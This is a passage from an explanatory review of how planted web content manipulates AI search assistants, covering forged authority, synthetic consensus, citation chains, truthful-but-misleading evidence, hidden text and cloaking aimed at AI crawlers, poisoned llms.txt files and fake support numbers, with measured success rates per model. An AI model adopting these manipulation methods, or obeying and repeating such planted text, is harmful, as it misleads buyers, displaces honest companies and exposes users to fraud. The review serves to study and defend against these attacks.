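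A model's resistance to instructions is a poor guide to its resistance to false evidence, as the gap between the first and last rows shows. But the attacks in those rows differ in several ways, and only the first two rows differ in wording alone. Most models resisted both kinds of hidden text, but on Gemini 3 Flash the hidden claim succeeded in 18.2% of trials and the hidden instruction in 2.3%. Forged authority succeeded more often than hidden claims, perhaps because the text was visible, because it appeared to come from an authority, or both. The last two attacks also replaced three results instead of one.

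In the citation chain, the review and the forum post both cite the same supposed authority, so the three pages should count as weaker support than three separate findings. Yet they succeeded more often than the pages that merely agreed. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models endorse an unfamiliar product only when there is an authority as well as agreement.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Each model faced each attack 44 times, so one success adds 2.3 percentage points in the last three columns.

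| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
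| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The overall figures understate how vulnerable some models are, because half of the attacks hardly ever worked. Gemini 3 Flash has an overall rate of 31.4% but endorsed the invented product in nearly three-quarters of the consensus trials. Cheaper models were often more vulnerable than larger models from the same family, as with Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. Chen and colleagues warn that customers who choose a cheaper model can get a less safe one without knowing it.

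The citation chain's success rate also varied by subject. Averaged over all the models, it succeeded in 65.7% of trials about consumer technology, 42.0% about law, 23.1% about health and 18.2% about finance. A request for a tray supplier is probably most like the consumer technology questions, though the researchers didn't test any similar request.

An attack could also affect an answer without winning an endorsement. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's goal. In 15.0% of the failed citation-chain trials, the answer scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's answer based on clean results. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, since the same was true in 2.5% of the failed trials with hidden instructions.

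Readers might notice that something is wrong with a manipulated answer. A second AI judge, which was not told about the attacks, gave an average credibility score of 0.39 to answers that endorsed the attacker's product and 0.79 to the rest. The models were worse at detecting problems in their own answers. On the consumer technology questions, they gave their own successfully manipulated answers 0.61, while the second judge gave them 0.30. Asking a model to review its own answer may therefore miss much of the problem.

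All of these success rates apply only when the planted pages reach the top of the search results. If an attacker managed that for one search in ten, a 24.8% success rate would mean success in about 2.5% of searches. The live test by Liu and colleagues suggests that getting pages to the top can be hard on subjects that already have plenty of coverage.

The scoring also has a weakness, because GPT-5.4 mini wrote the first drafts of the attack pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of GPT-5.4 mini's answers and agreed with every original verdict, but the researchers did not repeat this check for the other 12 models. The judges also counted recommendations that came with a warning to consult a professional, which is reasonable because the user still gets the product's name.

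Developers have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the table is a poor guide to which assistant is safest today. The differences between kinds of attack may last longer than the ranking of assistants.

### Three pages with one author

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages, using only Gemini 3 Flash. One page from the consensus attack succeeded in 39% of trials, two in 55% and three in 77%. Showing the same institutional page two or three times, or moving the planted pages further down the list, made little difference. They conclude that success depends on the number of distinct sources, not on repetition. However, the repeated page differed from the consensus pages in both its text and the kind of source it imitated, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of repetition.

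Agreement is good evidence when people reach the same conclusion separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Brackenholt's trays often leak. An honest page about the trays would report leaks 60% of the time if they often leak and 20% of the time if they don't. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2, or 3. Three reports multiply the odds by 27, from 1:9 to 27:9, which raises the probability to 75%.

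If one honest customer wrote all three pages, they contain only one person's experience, so the odds rise to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If Velmora's marketer wrote them and would have done so whether or not the trays leaked, they are no evidence, and the probability stays at 10%.

The assistant can't see who wrote the pages, but it can allow for the possibility of a campaign. Let *s* be the probability that a single campaign is behind all three, and assume that the campaign would publish them regardless of the truth. The pages then multiply the odds by

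$$\frac{(1-s)\,0.6^3+s}{(1-s)\,0.2^3+s}$$

With *s* = 0, this is 27. With *s* = 0.05, it falls to about 4.4, and the probability that the trays leak drops from 75% to 33%. A 5% suspicion has such a large effect because three honest pages would all wrongly report leaks only 0.8% of the time, whereas a campaign would always report them.

Sources can also be partly dependent. Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which uses the example in estimating whether AI systems are conscious, adds that two newspapers relying on one wire report are better evidence than two copies of one paper, but worse than two independent reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this. If the errors of *k* sources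 follow a normal distribution with the same variance, and each pair has correlation *ρ*, together they are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. Three sources are worth three if their errors are unrelated, 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5, and one if they always make the same error.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models make this kind of adjustment. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true.

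| Evidence for the false claim | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from different outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

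The two small models, Llama and phi4, accepted many more false claims when the same text appeared under three names, and the note about a shared source made no significant difference. Exact copies had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. This resembles the SearchGEO result and means that removing identical pages would not be enough, since a marketer can easily have a text reworded.

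Differences between models also help explain the apparent conflict between SearchGEO and *Whose Facts Win?*, since some models respond strongly to copies and others hardly at all. The test designs differed too. *Whose Facts Win?* made older open models choose between two answers, while SearchGEO placed its copies among genuine results that offered several alternatives.

A model with no knowledge of an invented person can't be expected to spot a lie about them, and the four models accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones. A small supplier may have almost as little real coverage as an invented person. Copying is not a reliable warning sign, because genuine news is often copied too. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of wire services, shared ownership and licensed content.

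A model may recognise that two documents share an origin and still count them as separate evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), using medical papers because one clinical trial often produces several. In each of three cases, they showed GPT-5.5 a trial's original paper and two later papers, and asked which of the later two came from an independent trial. It was right all ten times in each case. When they gave it the later paper from the same trial and asked it to combine the evidence, it marked that paper as independent confirmation all five times. The test was small, but the papers included study details that web pages about trays rarely have.

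Telling models to count each source once can make them give too little weight to independent reports. Shao and colleagues created problems with two sources and three reports from each, and told the models how dependent the reports were. When reports from one source erred independently, three that agreed should have counted as three. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each source once in all 744 such problems, and their answers were further from the correct probabilities than without it. For Brackenholt, the equivalent mistake would be to count three genuine customers on one forum as one.

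### True statements that mislead

Checking facts would not stop every misleading page. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) misled search agents with accurate information about a slightly different question. In their example, someone asks which film officially won Best Picture. The agent finds a page about the film the presenters first announced, and names that film as the winner.

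For each benchmark question *q* with correct answer *a*, the researchers wrote a similar question *q′* with a different answer *b*. They added documents that correctly answered *q′* to the search results and then asked *q*. They tested three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with three runs per question.

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, by 5.9 percentage points on average across all 12. Tongyi DeepResearch had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the xbench benchmark, where it gave the neighbouring answer *b* in 27.0% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the same benchmark fell only from 74.3% to 71.0%. One possible reason for the difference is that Tongyi opened the added documents more often. In an analysis of 100 runs for each model, both received snippets from these documents every time, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in only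 two.

The added documents had more influence late in a search. Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer in 15 of 100 runs when a document appeared in a late round, compared with 9 when it appeared early. Agreement among the documents also seemed to matter. Tongyi adopted a neighbouring answer in 20.2% of runs when ten documents all supported the same one, and in 15.0% when the ten supported answers to several different neighbouring questions.

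Relevant facts can also help, so a filter can't simply remove pages that contain them. Gemini's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one. The tests, like SearchGEO's, assumed successful retrieval, and most of the questions had a single correct answer, unlike a choice between suppliers.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out that a seller could publish accurate pages that match buyers' questions but miss an important requirement. For example, Velmora might truthfully advertise the cheapest recyclable trays, and an assistant might recommend them to a bakery that had asked for compostable ones. Brackenholt would then lose the order.

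True statements can also mislead in combination. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), researchers arranged accurate fragments about real news events to suggest unproven rumours. One set of posts reported that a police officer was present when the attack on Charlie Hebdo began, and later that he had died. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not establish the order of the deaths. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of 14 models accepted the suggested conclusion in more than 65% of runs.

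The arrangement mattered a great deal. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure, in which several AI agents selected, ordered and revised the fragments, reached 77.0%, compared with 26.8% for one agent with a single prompt. An attacker could similarly place a true report about Brackenholt's change of glue supplier next to a true report about leaking trays in local cafés, implying that Brackenholt's trays leaked when neither report states this.

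### Models that resisted every attack

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not endorse the attacker's product in any of its 264 SearchGEO trials, and GPT-5.4 mini endorsed it in only two. Both models received the same planted pages as the others, yet they resisted the forged authorities and false agreement. The vulnerability therefore looks like a flaw in particular models that developers can fix, rather than an unavoidable consequence of retrieval.

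The two models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. This resembles the calculation above, where a small suspicion of a campaign removes most of the value of agreement. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that GPT models relied more on what they learned in training. That protects users from new false claims but could make a model slow to notice a genuine recall. More searching did not guarantee safety, since DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.90 times on average and still had a success rate of 9.1%.

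A perfect score is also easier to reach when every promoted product is invented. A model that never recommended an unfamiliar name would get one, but it would also reject a real newcomer with good products, which Velmora may be. The main test has no category for this mistake. In a separate test on software installation, Claude Sonnet often rejected a genuine option, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted the invented ones.

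The researchers also wrote one set of pages and used it against all 13 models without adapting it to each one, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues revised each of their instructions after seeing how a model responded. Zero successes in 264 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%, and these trials were not fully independent because they reused the same 44 questions. Even Claude Sonnet's answers moved noticeably towards the attacker's goal in eight trials.

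SearchGEO tested only promotion. A cautious model can leave out a product it doesn't recognise at little risk to the user. But if three pages report that Brackenholt's trays failed a food-safety test, caution might lead the model to repeat the warning, because omitting a real danger seems worse than repeating a false one. Claude Sonnet's perfect score doesn't show how it would handle that case.

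## Paid promotion of some companies and displacement of others

When the bakery's purchasing manager asks for a tray supplier, the assistant may name three companies out of dozens. A search engine would list the others further down, where a buyer could still find them, but the assistant's answer leaves them out. A company that wants to be one of the three can improve its own pages, or it can pay an agency to publish praise for it across the web. Agencies advertise this service openly, and researchers have traced one network of paid articles from the accounts that publish them to the sources that assistants cite.

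### A contest for a few places

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, gave a model ten product descriptions and asked it to recommend the best five. In a list of fixed length, a product that gets in pushes another one out. The same is true of positions within a ranking. If *Δᵢ* is the number of places that company *i* gains among *n* ranked companies, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i = 0$$

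so when Velmora rises by three places, its competitors fall by three places between them. Real assistants can soften the contest by naming more companies. In the camera test by Nestaas and colleagues, Bing recommended both products until one of the pages carried an instruction.

The original GEO experiments also measured shares of a fixed total. Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo five web pages per question, rewrote one of them, and calculated how much of the answer came from each page, giving more weight to earlier passages. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%. This 41% relative gain is the main source of the often-repeated "up to 40%" figure. The other four pages' combined share fell from 80.7% to 72.8%.

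In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) complains that people often present this figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment gave the model the page as one of five, so it did not test whether a search engine would find it. It also did not measure clicks. The effect depended on a page's starting position. When the rewriting added references, the page ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the page ranked first lost 30.3%.

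Puerto and colleagues measured how early an answer cited a page and found much smaller benefits. They tried nine kinds of honest rewriting in six subject areas. Only three of the 54 combinations gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best result was an average rise of 0.36 places, from adding a summary to the top of a shop's product description. Moving a description to the front of the model's context raised it by 2.77 places, which suggests that ordinary search ranking still matters more than wording. The gains from rewriting also shrank towards zero as more of the ten sellers rewrote their descriptions.

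Martinez describes a test on 171,003 documents that included the search stage, in which rewriting the body of pages reduced citations by about 6% because search returned the new versions less often. But in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), unchanged pages lost visibility when their competitors rewrote theirs.

### Where honest optimisation ends

Brackenholt might move its certificates and delivery times to the top of its product page, while Velmora might pay for twenty articles that rank it first and are published under names that sound like news outlets. Both companies would be seeking visibility by changing text that a model reads, so honest and dishonest GEO can have the same aim and use the same channel.

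Martinez proposes four tests:

- The facts and their qualifications stay true.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The text informs people and contains no hidden orders to a model.
- The author discloses any commercial interest and doesn't invent faults in competitors.

Some methods in the original GEO paper could fail the second test because the experiments did not strictly require the added statistics to be real.

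Most people would condemn fake reviews, but there is dispute about accurate text that somebody paid for without saying so. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the Chinese rule that advertising must be identifiable, under which an unlabelled paid article is covert advertising even if every word is true. Caixin Global (2026) describes a benign form of GEO and uses the Chinese term "poisoning" for flooding the internet with false information. An accurate but unlabelled paid article breaks the advertising rule but is not poisoning in this sense.

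Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want disclosure in the answer itself. This makes sense because a label on the original article does not help a buyer who reads only the assistant's summary. However, Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotion could penalise small publishers that legitimately describe their own products, and Velmora may be one of them.

### A fictitious wristband on television

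China's annual consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March 2026 demonstrated dishonest GEO with a made-up wristband tracker, the "Apollo-9", whose supposed features included quantum-entanglement sensors. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider promoted it with the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two mainstream models recommended the wristband within hours after more than a dozen articles were uploaded. Three days later, several platforms were recommending it.

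The questions were about smart wearable devices in general, so the Apollo-9 had to compete with real products. That makes the result more worrying than most of those from Liu and colleagues, who usually asked about invented subjects with hardly any other coverage. But a television demonstration can't establish a success rate, because viewers don't see how many attempts failed.

ByteDance said that such systems did not affect its assistant Doubao, but Doubao cited purchased posts in the test by Liu and colleagues. Alibaba said that the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected. Even if that is true, a model that reasons well can still draw on false pages. Cheng quotes a researcher who called the practice unfair competition and a violation of consumers' rights. Chinese regulators later began a campaign that covers the practice.

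### From two purchased articles to 1,985 accounts

Tang and colleagues ordered two articles from a commercial GEO vendor to promote a company that did not exist. These were the only articles they knew for certain were paid promotion. One appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other on the news platform 360kuai. The researchers used the two accounts that published them to look for others. Their method relies on promotional articles having to name their client, and on ordinary writers rarely posting about the same obscure brand on several accounts on one day.

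1. A language model read the titles of an account's articles and proposed the names of possible clients.
2. The researchers' software kept names that were specific and rare in ordinary writing.
3. It searched for each name on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform that belongs to Baidu, and recorded every account with that name in a title.
4. It accepted a recently active account that showed at least one of three signs: promoting several clients, sharing a title with another account for the same client, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
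5. The accepted accounts supplied further names, and the search continued until it found few new accounts.

The search identified 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 accounts with 466,357 promotional articles, or placements.

The researchers inferred both totals. Only 11% of the placements have an identified client's name in the title, and the researchers classified most of the rest by the wording of their titles or with a trained text classifier. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles. For accounts, the reported precision of 92.3% is only slightly better than the 90.3% that accepting every sampled account would have scored, because the annotator judged that 65 of the 72 belonged to the network. The rule used in the study accepted five of the seven accounts outside the network.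 However, the search also missed accounts whose titles contained none of the searched names, and the researchers estimate that it found about two-thirds of those it could have reached on Bilibili.

The network mostly promotes ordinary products, such as dehumidifiers, cat food and exam courses. Its main format is the listicle, an article that answers a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, with a ranking that puts the client at the top. Listicles rose from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Ranking other brands below the client also implies that they are worse.

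These accounts have few followers (the median on Bilibili is nine), so their articles depend on search engines and assistants to reach readers. The accounts also share material. One title pattern, a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts, which creates the kind of apparent agreement that influences many models' answers.

For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements. Many described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. When Tang and colleagues asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. Google AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion, which may have embarrassed the client.

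The March broadcast used ranked lists as its main example. The share of the main Bilibili placements with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

### What nine assistants cited and named

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues questioned Wenxin, Metaso, 360 AI Search, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Gemini, ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews and Google AI Mode. In nine of the questions, they asked for recommendations in categories that the network promotes. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. The network's share of these pages depends on how much evidence is required to connect a page to it.

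| Definition | A cited page counts if | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | An account in the network wrote it | 4.5% |
| Extended | It meets the strict test, closely matches the title of a network article for the same client, or has a network account in its byline | 7.2% |
| Broad | It meets the extended test or names the client anywhere | 20% |

The broad figure includes honest reviews and news, while the strict one misses copies on other websites. ChatGPT cited the network only under the broad definition, so the finding that all nine assistants cite it holds only under that definition. Wenxin had the highest shares, at 18%, 22% and 38%, and took over a quarter of its citations from Baidu's own Baijiahao. The researchers modelled the questions on the network's titles, so these figures don't describe AI search in general.

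A second test covered 14 clients with long campaigns. The researchers asked eight of the assistants for recommendations in each client's category, three times each, and checked each answer for the client and for a leading brand outside the network. The client appeared in 52% of the 334 usable answers and the category leader in 68%. Even this gap is uncertain because there were only 14 questions, and the interval runs from 37 points in the leader's favour to 7 points in the client's.

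The 52% shows an association, not an effect of the placements. Estimating an effect would require knowing how often assistants named these companies before they paid, or how often assistants name similar companies that never paid. The rate for category leaders can't serve as this comparison because those companies are better known. Some of the clients also had genuine coverage, which may have contributed to the 52%.

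Tang and colleagues found no tendency for clients with more placements to be named more often, either here or among 40 further clients, which suggests that placements do not simply buy mentions. The category mattered more. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories and in at most 17% in four others. In the first test, they named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15% of the rest. Placements could explain this difference, but so could existing popularity, since a popular company would appear both on more pages and in more answers.

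The researchers also asked which GEO vendors were good. Of 25 answers, 21 recommended at least one vendor that advertises through the network.

### How little text is enough

Laboratory experiments can establish cause, because researchers change the text and compare the answers. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* tested the effect of a single mention of an invented brand. A group of AI agents rewrote one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles to mention one of 60 such brands. The new sentence was not allowed to recommend the brand, call it superior or give the model an order. In a small blind test, people judged the rewritten paragraphs to be promotional 31% of the time.

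The questions never named the brand. When they closely matched the article's subject, GPT-5 mini mentioned the brand in up to 62.7% of answers and recommended it in up to 45.3%. For broader questions about the category, the highest rates were 35.3% and 24.6%, mainly because the system retrieved the altered passage less often. A simpler method that used one request to a small model and no checking still reached a mention rate of 44.2%.

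These rates come from a small collection that lacks the competition found on the open web. The researchers also excluded product comparisons and articles that mentioned many brands, so the invented names had few rivals in the retrieved text. The experiment shows how easily a name can get into an answer but is a poor test of whether that name displaces another.

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) present FORGE, a benchmark covering 225 products in 15 categories, each with ten genuine search results. They replaced the main brand on some of the pages with an invented one and left the rest of the text unchanged. With the top three pages altered, 12 models named the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of answers. When a model named the brand, it put the brand first 57% of the time.

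The paper's title is true only under favourable conditions. One altered page at the top of the results produced rates of up to 27% among six open models, but the same page in any lower position produced rates of only 1% to 4%. An attacker may be able to reach the top position, since 52.4% of the first-ranked pages were user-generated content. Models were much easier to mislead about restaurants (81.7%) than about phones and computers (22.8%). They were harder to mislead in categories where different models tended to recommend the same brands when given no documents. This probably protects a regional tray maker less than a phone maker.

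FORGE also casts doubt on rankings of safe and unsafe models. Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO, the test by Chen and colleagues, but the least vulnerable in FORGE. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's product in SearchGEO but named the invented brand in 49.8% of its answers in FORGE. One likely reason is that FORGE's pages were real reviews with a changed name, so they looked less like a campaign. The models also had to answer from the ten pages they were given, without searching further.

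Unlike these two experiments, in which the beneficiary was imaginary, *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tested the promotion of real businesses over their real rivals, using stored copies of web pages. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours. An attacking model edited one of the retrieved pages, received the new ranking and tried again, up to 20 times. The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, compared with none of 160 runs on unedited pages. When the researchers repeated the successful edits in fresh sessions, the business came first 80.5% of the time.

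Claims again worked better than instructions. In visible text, invented claims and ready-made rankings reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions did so in 2 of 12. Most successes took several attempts, and only 12 trials succeeded on the first. The study used four questions and two models from one company, and the edited page was always among the sources. It therefore shows what a persistent business could do once its page has been retrieved, but doesn't measure how often businesses do it.

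### What the displaced companies lose

In one of the SIREN trials, the user asks for the top three operators of a wildlife tour, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommends three companies based on their reviews. The attacking model then adds made-up review figures to a fourth operator's page, in parts of the code that visitors don't normally see. In the final answer, the fourth operator comes first, two of the original companies move down a place, and the third is no longer listed, even though its own page hasn't changed.

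Caville and colleagues did not count how often the promoted business displaced another. However, in seven of the eight combinations of question and model, the promoted business was missing from the original list, so putting it first in a list of the same length must remove another business. FORGE can't provide that count either, because Luo and Chen themselves removed the real brand's name from the pages they altered. When they added a paragraph about the invented brand and left the real names in place, the attack was weaker on average, perhaps because those names led the model back to genuine products.

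Outside the laboratory, the losses are inferred, because GEOHunter recorded which companies appeared in answers but not which would have appeared without the network. The category leaders' 68% might have been the same or higher without the placements.

Lost orders are even harder to establish. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 buyers ask about trays and Velmora's campaign lowers Brackenholt's mention rate from 60% to 45%. Then 150 fewer buyers see Brackenholt's name. If 4% of them would have ordered, Brackenholt has lost six orders. Even if Brackenholt estimated its current mention rate, it would not know what the rate would have been without the campaign or how many buyers had asked.

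Some evidence supports the claim that visibility leads to sales. Caville and colleagues cite a study of the travel site Expedia, which found that an option's position affects whether customers look at it. That study concerned ordinary ranked lists, and the evidence for AI answers is thin. Martinez discusses a website whose visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after its owners optimised some pages, while visits to the unchanged pages grew 3.5-fold. The changes were estimated to have produced a further 1.82-fold increase, but a check on the method could not rule out chance. The study measured only the site's own gain, not any loss to its competitors.

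*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that publishes rewritten product pages on the live web and measures how AI search engines rank them. A similar test could record which products drop out of the rankings. But losing its place would not prove that Brackenholt had been wronged, because it could lose the same order to a rival with a more useful page. Brackenholt would also need evidence that the promotion was false or undisclosed.

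## False claims about an organisation, impersonation, and actions taken on them

When a campaign promotes Velmora, Brackenholt loses out because an answer has room for only a few names. Planted text can also target Brackenholt directly, by accusing it of something, presenting a stranger's phone number as its order line, or sending a customer's software agent to an address the company doesn't control. These falsehoods are easier to prove than a lost place in a ranking, because a company knows its own phone number and whether its trays ever failed a test. Proving that planted text caused them can still be hard, since language models also generate false accusations, numbers and addresses without drawing on any document.

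### Invented facts and complaints

Suppose Velmora's marketer posts that Brackenholt's trays failed a food-safety test. A search returns the thread, the model includes one commenter's report of a failed test in its answer, and the purchasing manager moves on to another supplier. An accusation can work even if the buyer thinks it is probably false, whereas promotion works only if the answer makes a company look like a good choice. If another supplier costs about the same, a 10% chance of a food-safety problem is reason enough to switch.

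Researchers can't easily test false accusations against real companies, because publishing one could do serious damage. Liu and colleagues used invented subjects in most of their live tests, and the television investigators praised a wristband that did not exist.

In *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered facts about eight real companies, including Stripe, Asana and Zapier, without publishing anything. They wrote their own versions of the companies' llms.txt files, which website owners can add to give language models a short description of the site and a list of useful links. They gave these files to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, together with accurate summaries of the companies' documentation, and asked it 24 factual questions, three per company. In one condition, each file also contained a wrong answer. Half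 of these wrong answers came with an instruction to the model, and half were plain false statements.

With the altered files, the model gave the planted answer to at least 21 of the 24 questions. It never did so with an unaltered file or no file. Only 12 of the planted answers came with an instruction, so at least nine of the 12 plain false statements worked. The model had the correct answer in its context every time and was told in every request to treat retrieved material as untrusted. Eight of the model's wrong answers cited the company's documentation, which contradicted them. A reader who saw the link but didn't open it would probably take the error for the company's own statement.

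The test used one small model, which answered each question once in each condition. The false text also appeared in what looked like the company's own file, which would carry more authority than a forum comment. An outsider could change that file only by gaining access to the website.

An attacker with a website can also hide a false story from the company it concerns. According to webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026), the security company SPLX demonstrated this in October 2025. Its server checked which program was requesting a page and sent invented content to AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI systems. The AI systems then repeated the content as fact. If someone used this method against Brackenholt, its staff could open the page in a browser and find nothing wrong.

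A false accusation in an answer may have been planted, but the model may also have confused two companies with similar names or made the story up. The operator can check whether the retrieved passages contain the claim and ask the question again with retrieval switched off. Brackenholt has no access to those passages, and a company that sues over a false answer also starts without that evidence.

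### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which a search finds few relevant documents. Planted text does well there because it has little competition. Suppose that *m* planted passages and *n* genuine ones match a question equally well, and that the software picks *k* of them at random. If there are at least *k* passages in total, the expected number of planted passages in the context is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{planted}] = \frac{k\,m}{m+n}$$

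Suppose an attacker plants three passages about a subject, and a system retrieves five passages on that subject at random. If there are 40 genuine passages, the system retrieves an average of 0.35 planted ones. If there are only two genuine passages, it retrieves all three planted ones, which make up 60% of what the model reads. Real attackers do better than chance because they word their text to match the question.

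The experiments described earlier are consistent with this. PoisonedRAG rarely succeeded once the collection held many more correct texts. The posts by Liu and colleagues were far more effective for an invented concept than for a subject with plenty of existing coverage.

A well-known company can also have a data void around a particular question. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a person who called a fake support number for Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery-delivery service. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, so any support number that a search found for it was wrong.

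Claims about invented events have the same advantage. Hundreds of pages may praise Brackenholt's trays, but none of them will refute a claim that the company failed a test that never took place. Extensive accurate coverage therefore probably protects a company better against general claims about its quality than against a specific new accusation.

### Phone numbers and addresses given out in a company's name

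In 2025 Alex Rivlin searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer-service number because he needed a shuttle to his cruise ship. According to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), he called a number highlighted in Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above the search results. The man who answered knew the price of the shuttles in Venice and where they stopped. Rivlin gave the man his card details and agreed to pay $768. Two fraudulent charges appeared the next day, and Rivlin cancelled the card and got the money back.

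The Post then found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. According to the Post, fraudsters usually post a number they control on review sites, message boards and other websites, claiming it belongs to a company's customer-service centre. If enough pages repeat the number, a search engine, or an assistant that uses similar signals, may treat it as reliable.

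The same steps would work against Brackenholt. A café owner could ask an assistant for Brackenholt's order line, be given a fraudster's number and pay a deposit for trays. Brackenholt would lose the sale and later have to deal with an angry customer whose order it never received. Brackenholt would learn of the problem from the complaint, whereas a company that drops out of a recommendation hears nothing. But by then other customers may have called the same number, and some may blame Brackenholt without ever contacting it.

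Security companies have found the planted pages behind some of these numbers. In July 2025, ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* reported dozens of PDF files on a University of Michigan file-sharing service, all uploaded within 24 hours, that gave false contact details for companies in several industries. The same details appeared on other university and government websites and in comments on sites such as Goodreads. ZeroFox believes that models treated the numbers as reliable because they appeared on many sites, some with .edu or .gov addresses. If so, this is another case of repetition being treated as independent confirmation, though ZeroFox did not measure how much the repetition or the addresses contributed.

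Aurascape, another security company, described a similar campaign in December 2025. When its researchers asked an assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them the number of a fraudulent call centre. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number, which the assistant called "commonly used". Aurascape traced the campaign to text on compromised government and university sites, blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Both companies sell protection against such threats, and their reports give examples without measuring how often this happens. But the same number appearing for two competing airlines is strong evidence that it was planted, because a model would be very unlikely to generate a fraudster's working number twice by chance.

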